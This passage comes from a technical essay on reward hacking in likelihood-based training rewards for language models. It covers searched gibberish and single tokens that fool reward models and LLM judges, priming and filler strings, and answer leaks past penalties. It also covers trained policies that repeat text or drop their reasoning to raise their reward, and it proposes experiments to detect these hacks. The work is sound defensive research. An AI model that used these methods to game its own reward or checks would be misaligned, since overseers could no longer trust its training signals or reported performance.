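For q = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.99, and the clipped score is 0.086 nats better than with the accurate probability. But if q is 0.8 and the scorer starts out accurate, it stays there, because the gradient at that point is still q − r, which is zero. Complete confidence would score higher, but gradient descent would not move toward it. Training from a roughly accurate start would therefore achieve only part of the gain from overconfidence.

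That makes the control usefully stricter, because a message that merely made the scorer overconfident would have to outperform a scorer that may already be overconfident. For the same reason, the control's gain of 0.200 doesn't measure how much the source text helped. A plain log-probability score for the control would help separate the source text's contribution from the effect of overconfidence, but Ranard doesn't report one for equations. An easier check would be to sharpen all of the original scorer's probabilities by one fixed amount and see how far the clipped score rises.

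### Today's score and a future optimiser

The trained control is good evidence about whether a shortcut explains GPT-5.5's present score, but whether an optimiser could find a higher-scoring message is a separate question. Ranard did not train GPT-5.5 on this reward, so it had no opportunity to learn the scorer's weaknesses, and its forecasts still beat a scorer trained to do without them. Copied text or a lucky format is therefore unlikely to explain its whole gain.

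An optimiser's behaviour is harder to predict, because it depends on which outputs the policy tries as well as on which would receive a high reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this for language models that judge whether an answer is correct. For each of 14 families of tricks, it multiplies the probability that the policy writes the trick by the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. It uses the product to predict, before training, which tricks the policy will exploit. To test policies with different habits, the experimenters first fine-tuned them on their own correct answers, with 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent replaced by tricks.

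A simple model shows how the two factors combine for a likelihood-based reward. Suppose a policy writes a shortcut with probability ε and an honest forecast otherwise, and the average rewards are s and g. The expected reward is εs + (1 − ε)g. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of writing the shortcut is

ε(1 − ε)(s − g)

The sign depends only on whether the shortcut receives a higher reward than the forecast. The speed also depends on ε, and training does not move a policy toward the shortcut if the policy never writes it.

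A weak predictor is therefore the riskier case. If some message could earn as much as the trained control, s − g would be −0.082 for GPT-5.5, so training would discourage the shortcut. For GPT-5.4 nano with low reasoning, s − g would be about +0.039 on the estimate above, so training would favour it. Nano might learn to forecast better before it found the shortcut, but the reward would not favour that order. Developers also often experiment on small models, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama with likelihood-based rewards.

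Nano's failure doesn't prove that such a message exists. The policy can't change the scorer's weights, and in Ranard's pilot, source text placed in the message slot earned no reward. So it is somewhat reassuring if a predictor beats the control, but a loss only means that the shortcut hasn't been ruled out.

Averages can also hide part of the risk for a strong predictor. A policy could forecast the equations where it is likely to be right and use a shortcut on the rest, which would earn more than either strategy alone. Ranard reports GPT-5.5's average advantage over the trained control but not the share of equations on which the control won. The average also hides variation between shortcuts, which matters because a policy needs only one that works. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a judge's error rate on a particular string differed from the average for that string's family by up to 67 percentage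 points.

### The argument from the true target

Ranard names two strategies that the trained control does not cover. A predictor could keep making real forecasts while adding wording that primes the scorer. It could also find highly idiosyncratic strings that exploit the scorer in ways no natural fine-tuning would reproduce.

Ranard replies that the scaffold limits how much either could gain. The scaffold encourages copying, so the true-target condition, where copying gives exactly the right answer, shows how much can be gained this way. He concedes that this isn't a strict maximum, since a strange enough string might do better. But he doubts that an uninformative shortcut could come close to it across varied equations, and he points to the 16.3 percent of equations on which GPT-5.5's forecasts already score −0.10 or better.

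The reply works well against a shortcut that replaces forecasting altogether and wins everywhere, but it is much weaker against priming added to a real forecast. Such priming can gain at most 0.10 on the 16.3 percent of equations where the forecast already scores within 0.10 of the true target. Since the true target scored 0.271 higher than GPT-5.5's forecasts on average, the gap on the other equations must average about 0.30. Priming therefore has the most room to raise a policy's score where its forecasts fail.

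Added priming also doesn't need to come near the ceiling to affect training. The methods described earlier compare several messages for the same equation, so the effect depends on how large the priming bonus is relative to the reward for a better forecast. That reward can be small. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 gained only 0.010 from high instead of low reasoning, although it used about ten times as many reasoning tokens (4,790 against 466). The gain from medium to high reasoning was 0.004, which is hardly distinguishable from zero. A stock phrase that added 0.02 to any forecast's score would raise it twice as much as the change from low to high reasoning did, and the score would still be far below the true target's.

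The reply puts a limit on the damage idiosyncratic strings could do, but doesn't show whether such strings exist. The information-theoretic limit on uninformative messages doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to the clipped score. Ranard says testing the remaining routes would require optimising messages directly against a frozen scorer that has learned the scaffold.

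## Searching directly for strings that fool the scorer

Controls made of ordinary text can miss rare messages that an optimiser would find. Suppose one message in 100,000 exploited a flaw in the scorer. A random sample of 1,363 messages, one for each equation in Ranard's benchmark, would contain none about 99 times out of 100. A training run that sampled a million messages would probably include several.

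Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found this kind of difference in process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. When they had GPT-4o rephrase solutions without changing the mathematics, the rewards from two 7-billion-parameter models usually changed by less than 0.1. They then trained a policy to maximise the reward from Skywork-1.5B, a smaller relative of one of these models. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 43 percent of the gain, although rephrasing usually had little effect in the first test. Model size could explain part of the difference, because the first test covered only the larger models.

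### What searches found in reward models and judges

Other reward models give a whole answer a single score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text outside natural language, with the reward model's score as the only feedback. They tested the result on 100 new prompts, with eight texts per prompt. The table shows average scores for the more successful of their two search versions.

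| Reward model | GPT-5 reference answers | Random tokens | Gibberish found by search | Share of that gibberish that outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 17.48 | −3.42 | 43.78 | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.12 | −7.94 | 16.86 | 97.9% |

The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Random tokens almost never outscored GPT-5's responses, so a control that used only random tokens would have suggested that both reward models were safe.

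Tiwari and colleagues also searched for tokens that raise a process reward when added to a flawed solution. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on eight solutions to problems from 2025.

| Process reward model | Reward on new solutions | Reward with 100 optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
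| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The samples are small, but the effect on Skywork-1.5B is very large. The same search achieved little against the other two models.

Language models used as judges can accept much simpler strings. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the reference answer and a response with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. Across ten such responses and five sets of questions, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted 80.6 percent as correct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues first noticed the problem when a policy in training collapsed into writing little but such responses, which the Qwen judge kept rewarding.

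A length limit would stop some of these attacks. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' search against the Llama-based model, the gibberish was up to 2,048 tokens long, and cutting it to 1,792 tokens lowered its average score from more than 30 to about 7. Ranard's messages are far shorter, because the targets have at most 400 characters. But the attack on Skywork-1.5B needed only 100 tokens, and the judges accepted single characters.

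### Why a hidden target makes the search harder

A judge or reward model scores the string itself, and an attacker wants the same result for every item, either a "yes" or a high number, so one string can work on many items. A likelihood scorer computes the probability of a target given the string. The target differs from item to item, so no fixed string can indicate all the targets.

Research on prompts that force a chosen output does not settle what is possible here, because in that research the attacker knows the output. Tiwari and colleagues mention two examples: short sequences that trigger a particular misbehaviour on many inputs, and sequences that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Applied to a likelihood scorer, such a search would choose z to maximise

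log p(y ∣ x, z)

for a target y that the attacker already has. The best z might simply encode y, and a policy that cannot see the target could not write it.

For a hidden-target reward, the relevant quantity is an average over new papers:

G(f) = E[ s(X, f(X, W), Y) − s(X, ∅, Y) ]

Here s is the clipped score, W is the source text that only the predictor sees, ∅ is an empty slot, and f is the rule that produces the message. A fixed string is the special case in which f ignores its inputs.

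A fixed string could still have a positive G, because the targets share features. In Ranard's benchmark, for example, each scored target ends with the command that closes the equation. The overconfidence that the floor rewards could also help on many targets, so it is probably the closest counterpart to a judge that always answers "yes".

A string computed from the source text could gain more, but it would be harder to classify. It might pack the paper's notation into a code that one scorer can use but people cannot read. This would be context stuffing, even if it looked like gibberish.

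### Direct evidence on unseen text

The closest evidence comes from soft prompts, the learned vectors discussed earlier. In *Compress, Then Prompt*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compressed language models by removing weights or storing them less precisely. They then froze each model and learned a single set of vectors to put before every text in a web corpus, training the vectors to maximise the text's log-probability. Because all the texts shared these vectors, the vectors could not encode any one target. The researchers report that the learned prompts also helped on other datasets.

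This shows that an input without item-specific information can make unseen text more probable, but the compressed models had unusually large errors to correct. Removing 75 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights instead of 62.5 percent raised its perplexity on web text from 14 to 53, an extra loss of 1.3 nats per token. An uncompressed scorer probably has less room for improvement, and a policy can write only tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

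The evidence for ordinary tokens is weaker. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) added extra tokens after each word and reports that perplexity on one sentence fell from 27.9 to 25.5. But the sentence was a selected example, and the model was an older recurrent network trained with the extra tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that when models read long text through a moving window, several initial tokens had to stay in view to keep perplexity stable. Ranard's short prompts stay in view throughout, so this benefit does not apply to them.

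Filler is a more realistic possibility with recent models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can learn to compute with meaningless dots, given suitable training data. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that two large open-weight models benefit from filler without special training. Putting dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2, which belongs to the same family as Ranard's second scorer.

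The filler positions seem to hold calculations specific to each problem. Brauer and colleagues copied the model's internal state at these positions from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from about rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's predictions for the second. If filler worked the same way in a message slot, the predictor would receive credit for calculations the scorer had done.

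It is unclear whether this would happen on Ranard's task. Brauer and colleagues measured accuracy, not likelihood, and included filler in their worked examples. Filler before the question did not help. In Ranard's scaffold, the scorer reads the equation's opening before the message, but it often has little else to calculate from. A filler message of the same length as the forecast would be an easy addition to his empty-slot baseline.

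The effect also varies between models, so a string that helps one scorer could harm another. Brauer and colleagues found only a small gain for Qwen 3 480B on one task and none on addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains for Qwen3-235B, but Qwen3.5-397B was very sensitive to the type of filler. On multiplication, one number sequence raised its accuracy slightly from 90.6 percent, while lists of ordinary words lowered it almost to zero, often because the model stopped giving short answers.

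None of these experiments searched for tokens that raise an intact, frozen scorer's probabilities on unseen text.

### The missing experiment

Ranard's benchmark already has most of what such a search would need. An experimenter could split the papers so that about 900 equations go to the search and 450 to the test. The scorer would preferably be fine-tuned on the scaffold first, as in Ranard's prose experiment, and would then stay frozen throughout. One search would look for a fixed string, and another would train a policy to write a message from each paper's source text. The experimenter would choose the final string and policy before scoring any test paper.

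All messages would have the same length limit. The 40 extra characters that Ranard's context control allowed would leave room for a short string after a full-length forecast. To keep the comparison fair, the forecast without the string would get filler as long as the string.

| Message | Comparison | What a higher score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Searched fixed string | Filler | The string primes the scorer |
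| Searched fixed string | Forecast | Priming alone earns more than forecasting |
| Forecast plus searched string | Forecast plus filler | The reward pays for priming added to a real forecast |
| Another equation's forecast plus searched string | Another equation's forecast plus filler | The string helps even without a relevant forecast |
| Searched message written from the source text | Message by the same policy for another paper | The message contains something specific to the paper, which may be copied text |

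The comparison with mismatched forecasts would help explain how a string works. A string that prepares the scorer for equations in general should raise the score whatever forecast is in the slot. A string that makes the scorer copy the message more confidently should raise the score when the forecast is correct and lower it when the forecast is mismatched. A policy with accurate forecasts would earn a higher reward from either kind of string.

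The test papers are necessary because a search also favors strings that scored well by chance. The difference between GPT-5.5's high and medium reasoning has a standard error of 0.003 on the full benchmark. If the scores of useless strings varied by the same amount, the best of 10,000 would appear to gain about 0.014 on 900 equations. On 450 test equations, the standard error would be about 0.005, so a real gain of 0.02 should still be detectable.

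A gain that appeared only on the search papers would come from luck or memorisation. A gain that carried over to new papers but not to a second scorer would point to a quirk of the first scorer. If the gain also carried over to the second scorer, it would come from a weakness or a kind of priming that both models share, and adding the second scorer to the reward would not remove it.

A failed search would be much weaker evidence than a successful one. Tiwari and colleagues' token search failed against the Qwen process reward model. Even on the solutions used for the search, the reward fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with 100. But when they trained a policy on the same reward, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write one generic sentence promising to solve the problem. The token search could not find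 this hack because it always left the flawed reasoning in place.

An experimenter could check whether a search is strong enough to find a message known to exist. Given the target, the search should find messages that score about as well as the target itself. A harder check would be to fine-tune a copy of the scorer so that a secret phrase improves its predictions, then see whether the search finds the phrase. If a search that passed both checks found no strings that fool the scorer, that result would be more informative, but it would not rule out strings that are harder to find.

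### Fluency filters and scorer ensembles

A fluency filter rejects messages to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It would probably stop much of the gibberish, but Zhang and colleagues' texts contain repeated fragments, and repetition can make nonsense more predictable. A filter also restricts the search. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) found that a stronger perplexity penalty made learned prompts more fluent but less accurate on their task.

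A filter that rejects high-perplexity strings would still let through fluent shortcuts, including the stock phrases that judges accepted and the generic sentence that maximised the Qwen process reward. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that, among reasonable prompts for a task, lower-perplexity prompts tend to work better. The filter might therefore favour strings that prime the model effectively.

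The filter could also reject good forecasts. Suppose it measures log p(Z ∣ X) with the same model that does the scoring. For an exact forecast, Z equals Y, so the message has the same log-probability as the target does without a message. A strict filter would therefore reject exact forecasts of the equations the scorer gives the lowest probability, which is where a forecast is most useful. Giving the filter the full source text would reduce this problem, but surprising correct forecasts would still be at a disadvantage.

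An ensemble combines several scorers so that a message has to work on more than one. The strictest version uses the smallest lift that any scorer gives. With plain log-probability, the earlier limit on uninformative messages then implies

E[ minⱼ liftⱼ ] ≤ minⱼ E[ liftⱼ ] ≤ minⱼ D₀ⱼ

where D₀ⱼ is scorer j's prediction error without a message. On average, an uninformative message can gain no more than the error of the best scorer. Taking the minimum also lowers the reward for a real forecast if one of the scorers cannot use it.

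Ensembles help most when their members have different weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of good and hacked answers. The models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average, but each had at least one weak category, and the worst results varied by model and type of attack. *RLPrompt* (2022) also found that prompts learned through search can be model-specific. The learned prompts always beat a human-written one when small GPT-2 models generated the text, but the human-written prompt generally did better with larger GPT-2 models.

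An ensemble of judges can fail when its members accept the same bad responses. On one set of mathematics questions, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted 87.7 percent of the empty responses and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 78.7 percent. These rates add up to 166.4 percent, so the two judges must have accepted at least 66.4 percent of the same responses, and requiring them to agree would not have helped much. Adding o1, which accepted 6.3 percent, would have reduced the joint rate to at most that figure, but almost all of the protection would have come from o1.

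Repeated votes from one model are not a substitute. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write out its reasoning and vote five times. Its error rate rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent on school arithmetic, but fell from 51.4 to 5.3 percent on a set of questions from many subjects.

Training a policy on an ensemble's reward will also search for messages that fool every scorer in the ensemble. Keeping one scorer out of training would help developers detect this, because the reward from the other scorers would rise without a matching rise in the held-out scorer's score. The held-out scorer would be much less useful as an independent check if developers also used its scores to choose between policies.

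## What policies did when trained on likelihood rewards

A training run is also a search for high-scoring messages, but it starts from the messages the policy already tends to produce and builds on whatever the policy happens to sample. Several published runs use likelihood rewards, but none appears to use Ranard's, so the evidence comes from related designs, mostly with policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

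Bad output after training doesn't always mean that the policy hacked its reward. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a reward of 0 or 1 at random, its output degenerated severely, although there was nothing to exploit. The change in reward during training is a better guide. If the reward rose while an independent measure of the text got worse, the policy probably hacked it. If the reward never rose, the optimisation failed. A policy may also stop reasoning because its reasoning made the target harder to predict, in which case the reward worked as intended.

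### Rewards for the policy's own text

The clearest hacking occurred when the reward was the likelihood of text the policy itself had written. As a comparison with their own method, Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained policies on competition mathematics to maximize the log-probability of their whole responses. Each additional token can only lower this log-probability, so the reward favors short responses. Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

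They then divided the reward by the response's length and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which quickly exploited the new reward by writing longer responses. For example, if a 100-token answer averages −1.0 nats per token, adding 300 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.325 without improving the answer.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour with a frozen scorer. Its prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Rewarding only the constraints can lead to a different hack. One policy trained this way was asked to explain some code without using any word more than five times, and it answered only "config".

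To protect the quality of the answers, Yoon and colleagues tried adding a likelihood bonus:

reward = v + 0.1 · exp(ℓ), if v > 0

Here v is the share of constraints the response meets, and ℓ is the response's average log-probability per token under the scorer, a frozen copy of the starting model that receives the request without the constraints. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

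| Training reward | Constraint score | Quality | ℓ | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus fixed bonus above a lower bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Constraints plus fixed bonus between two bounds | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

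With the likelihood bonus, the policy learned to repeat itself, and distinct pairs of adjacent tokens fell from 71 to 18 percent of all pairs. Likelihood rose while quality halved, so the policy was clearly hacking the reward.

The bonus was small, rising from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting one more of two constraints would add 0.5. The training algorithm probably magnified its effect. Yoon and colleagues used GRPO, which divides the differences in reward within each group of responses by their standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group meet the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and after the division a difference of a few thousandths counts as much as a whole constraint would in another group. Giving a likelihood reward a small weight therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect.

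To solve this, they rewarded likelihood only within a range. Before training, they sampled one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, and used their likelihoods as the lower and upper bounds. A response between the bounds earned a fixed bonus if it met at least one constraint. A response above the upper bound earned nothing, even for the constraints it met.

The upper bound mattered even with a fixed bonus. With only a lower bound, the likelihood kept rising past it and quality fell to 3.51, although the policy earned no extra reward for the increase. This may be because very predictable text was a safe way to stay above the bound. Across five model settings, training with both bounds kept quality at its starting level and achieved 43 percent of the improvement in constraint scores that the constraint-only reward produced.

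Repetition would not raise the reward in the same way if the target were hidden, but the runs show how readily a policy finds a shortcut to higher reward when one exists.

### Reasoning that disappears

When the reference answer is hidden, training has most often shortened the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on short-answer mathematics, long proofs and general instructions. The policy scored its own reasoning. The table compares the Llama results with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write the reference answer without reasoning. Each reasoning length includes about five tokens of formatting.

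| Data | Reward | Reasoning tokens, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Perplexity after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics answers (MATH) | Log-probability | 327 → 299 | 67.3 → 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Proofs | Log-probability | 474 → 9 | 3.62 → 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Proofs | Average token probability | 474 → 9 | 3.62 → 3.05 | 3.04 |
| Proofs | Probability | 474 → 470 | 3.62 → 3.62 | 3.04 |
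| General instructions | Log-probability | 134 → 14 | 3.85 → 2.56 | 2.56 |
| General instructions | Probability | 134 → 59 | 3.85 → 4.84 | 2.56 |

Reasoning helped on short answers. The model trained with the log-probability reward reached 43.3 percent accuracy on MATH, compared with 14.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning without reasoning. Its reasoning became shorter early in training, then grew longer again.

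On proofs, the reasoning almost disappeared while the reward rose. The average log-probability per token increased from −1.287 to −1.112, a gain of 0.175 nats. Supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning reached −1.113, so the remaining reasoning contributed essentially nothing to the gain. The improvement came from the supervised term in the gradient and from dropping reasoning that had lowered the log-probability. On MATH, the average was −0.79 with reasoning and −0.97 without it, so reasoning added about 0.18 nats per token.

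This looks like a sensible response to unhelpful reasoning. Before training, longer reasoning for a given question tended to go with a lower log-probability for the correct answer, on both mathematics and proofs, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning long, either by penalising short reasoning or by penalising departures from the original model more strongly. Both methods kept it long, but performance got worse. They also tried fine-tuning the model to write reference answers after its own reasoning before reinforcement learning. That model kept its reasoning but only matched supervised fine-tuning.

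The runs may also have been too short for the policies to learn reasoning that helps. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to earlier experiments with JEPO, which rewards the logarithm of the answer's average probability over several sampled chains of thought. Models trained with JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, but those runs were about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Ranard's prose results suggest why progress would be slow. Over 400 tokens, even GPT-5.5's forecasts beat source text by only 0.011 nats per token, so a policy has to learn from a very small benefit amid a lot of noise.

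On proofs, the plain probability reward is too small to be useful, so the policy learned almost nothing and its reasoning stayed long. On general instructions, the same reward shortened Llama's reasoning and made its predictions worse. Neither result suggests hacking. The proof result also shows that stable reasoning length is a poor sign that a reward is working, since the policy that kept the most reasoning had learned almost nothing.

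### A collapse that is harder to classify

Wang, Liu and colleagues reported a similar collapse and attributed it to the reward. They trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs and compared their own rewards with a re-implementation of RLPR, Yu and colleagues' method, which rewards average token probability. Under the RLPR reward, reasoning on both Llama models soon became short and repetitive, and a language-model judge consistently rated its quality low. Under their own rewards, the reasoning stayed long and varied.

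Their explanation, that an average rewards easy tokens, is plausible, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs don't fully fit it. With the average token probability as the reward, Llama's reasoning on MATH stayed at about 320 tokens. Its reasoning on proofs collapsed in length, but it shrank just as much under the log-probability reward, which doesn't favour easy tokens in the same way. The length of the target seems to matter at least as much as the averaging.

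The benchmark scores complicate the picture further. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Re-implemented RLPR | Sum weighted by −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 43.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 50.8 | 56.2 |

On the 8B model, the RLPR policy beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.8 points, which it should not have done if it had only learned to hack its reward. On school arithmetic it scored 65.0, compared with 29.0 for supervised fine-tuning. The policy may have kept useful reasoning for arithmetic and dropped reasoning for the many prompts where it didn't help. Or the short reasoning could have primed the model to answer without helping it work out the answer.

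Neither the curves nor the benchmark scores can distinguish between these explanations. Rescoring the reference answers without the reasoning would show whether the reasoning was useless, in which case shortening it was sensible. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning from another question, as in the swap proposed for Ranard's equations, would test for priming.

The clearest sign of priming in a training run is the generic advice in the story plans from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*. The plans were more varied after the random-chapter subtraction, but this is only indirect evidence because it doesn't show how much reward the generic advice had earned.

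### Counting reflections

A likelihood reward can also be designed to detect particular behaviour in the reasoning. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models for creative writing with a two-part reward. For the ranking part, they measured the probability of a human-chosen reference text placed after the policy's reasoning and complete response, and rewarded each response according to how many others in its group it beat. This resembles Ranard's scaffold, where the scorer also reads the policy's version of a text before the true one.

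The other part rewards reflection. It counts reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and that leave the reference text more probable than it was before the step. If n steps qualify, the reward is

tanh(n / τ)

where τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. Jiang and colleagues count the steps, rather than adding up the gains, to prevent the policy from exploiting local fluctuations in probability. The levelling-off is meant to discourage needlessly long reasoning.

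Counting doesn't remove the incentive behind pump-and-dump, because steps that lower the probability aren't penalized. Suppose the log-probability goes from −2.0 to −2.5, −2.2, −2.7 and finally −2.4. If both upward steps contain "wait", the policy is credited with two successful reflections, even though the reference text has become less probable overall. If the changes were pure noise, about half of all steps containing a reflection phrase would count as successful. The tanh function limits how much reward a policy can get this way, but the first few such steps still increase the reward.

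Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3 across four writing benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 59.9 after training with both the ranking and reflection parts. It averaged 57.2 with the ranking part alone and 56.5 with the reflection part alone. On one creative writing benchmark, the reflection part alone lowered the score from 71.9 to 68.6. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may encourage superficial overthinking.

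Hacking would explain that drop, but the ablation doesn't show whether the reward rose or how often the policy wrote reflection phrases. The ranking part alone barely changed the average, so these scores show no sign of hacking, or of much learning. To support the ranking part, Jiang and colleagues also compare its rankings with those from stronger models, and report mean rank correlations of 0.54 (Kendall) and 0.58 (Spearman). That is moderate agreement, and a policy that optimises the ranking will tend to produce the kinds of responses that the two sets of rankings order differently.

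### When the writer can give away the answer

A different problem arises when the message should help another model find an answer without containing it. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite mathematics questions so that other models could solve them more easily. During training, the solvers were three frozen Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rewriting model didn't see the reference answer, but it could often work it out, or learn it from repeated attempts at the same question, and include it in the rewrite.

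The main reward was 1 if the solver answered correctly. To discourage leaks, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a penalty λ whenever

PPL(Y ∣ original question) / (PPL(Y ∣ rewritten question) + ε) > τ

PPL is the perplexity of the reference answer Y under a separate judge model, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and τ is a tolerance. If we ignore ε, the ratio is simply the exponential of the lift. The penalty therefore applies when

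lift > ln τ

This penalty reverses the sign of a hidden-target reward such as Ranard's, so a message that makes the target much more probable lowers the score instead of raising it. The same measurement can serve both purposes because it shows only that the answer has become easier to predict, which counts as success or cheating depending on the task.

Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose early in training and later declined, which Zhou, Cheng and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Across three solvers and two benchmarks, omitting the penalty lowered final accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen3-0.6B on a school-mathematics benchmark, where accuracy was 61.6 percent with the penalty and 59.4 percent without it. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with questions rewritten by the model before reinforcement learning, so training without the penalty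 still produced about 80 percent of the gain.

The decline is a little puzzling, because if the rewriting model were leaking correct answers, a weak solver should do better on new questions too. The reinforcement learning data contained only 2,048 questions, so the model may have memorised their answers, learned to insert them, and then inserted wrong answers into other questions. The ablation can't confirm this explanation because it measures accuracy, not how often the rewritten questions contained an answer.

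Zhou, Cheng and colleagues say that the penalty suppresses verbatim leaks. It could still miss several kinds of help. One of their own examples asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The rewritten question asks for the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3. The model has already found the first and last terms, but the judge must still calculate the sum to predict 4950, so the judge's perplexity may hardly change. One could call this a helpful clarification or a partial solution. A policy could go further and leave only a trivial last step.

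Averaging over tokens can hide a leak in a long answer. If the rewritten question reveals one token of a ten-token answer and raises its probability from 0.01 to 1, the total gain is 4.6 nats but the lift is 0.46 nats per token. The perplexity ratio is 1.58, which a tolerance of 2 would allow. A policy could also use a hint that the solver can use but the judge does not recognize.

Even a leak that the penalty catches can pay. Suppose the solver succeeds with probability p₀ on an honest rewrite and p₁ on a leaking one. Leaking raises the expected reward whenever

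p₁ − p₀ > λ

For hard questions, where p₀ is close to zero, a penalty of 0.5 would not deter a leak that makes the solver almost certain to succeed. It can also penalize honest rewrites, because removing an ambiguity can make the answer to an easy question obvious to the judge.

### Frozen scorers and policies that score themselves

Most of the training evidence on hidden targets comes from policies that score themselves, whereas Ranard proposes a frozen scorer. When a policy scores itself, training changes both its messages and its predictions of the target.

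It is possible to measure these changes separately by saving the model before training and scoring both sets of messages with both versions. Let R(a, b) be the average reward when version a writes the messages and version b scores them, with 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after. Then

R(1, 1) − R(0, 0) = [R(1, 0) − R(0, 0)] + [R(1, 1) − R(1, 0)]

The left bracket is the gain from the new messages under the original scorer, and the right bracket is the further gain from changing the scorer while keeping those messages. A private code would produce a large right bracket and little or no gain in the left one, because the original model couldn't decode it. Ordinary supervised learning would produce the same pattern, so one would also have to score the targets using the new model without a message. If the new messages helped the new model but not the original or an unrelated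 one, a private code would be the more likely explanation.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which is close to the no-message condition, showed that the messages contributed nothing on proofs. Without that comparison, the rising reward would have looked like successful training in reasoning. The lagging baseline in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, because the current model still computes the probability that follows the reasoning.

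Zhao, Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a frozen scorer and one that changes along with the policy, using their self-confidence reward. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer, the policy began appending already-solved problems to its answers after about 100 updates. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. With the changing scorer, training stayed stable, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

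Their other experiments suggest that conclusion is too general. When they applied the original recipe to Qwen2.5-7B with a scorer that updated with the policy, the model solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training made it worse. To stabilise the run, they simplified the prompt, used more samples per problem and cut the learning rate by a factor of 30. The per-token log-probability reward, which Qwen2.5-1.5B exploited with long responses, was also computed from the policy's current weights. So was a reward for low entropy, which led the same model to repeat one character whatever the prompt.

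So neither design is safe in general when the policy writes the text that earns the reward. The comparison is even weaker evidence for hidden targets, because appending a solved problem would not normally increase the reward there. A direct test would train two copies of a policy on the same hidden targets, one with a frozen scorer and one scoring itself, and evaluate both sets of messages with a model not used in either run.

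### What a training run adds

Training can reveal hacks that static controls miss because it tests what a policy will learn to write, so the experimenter doesn't have to think of the shortcut in advance. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training exposed repetition without anyone having to propose it as an attack. A control made from the starting model's responses would have provided little warning, because those responses were not especially repetitive.

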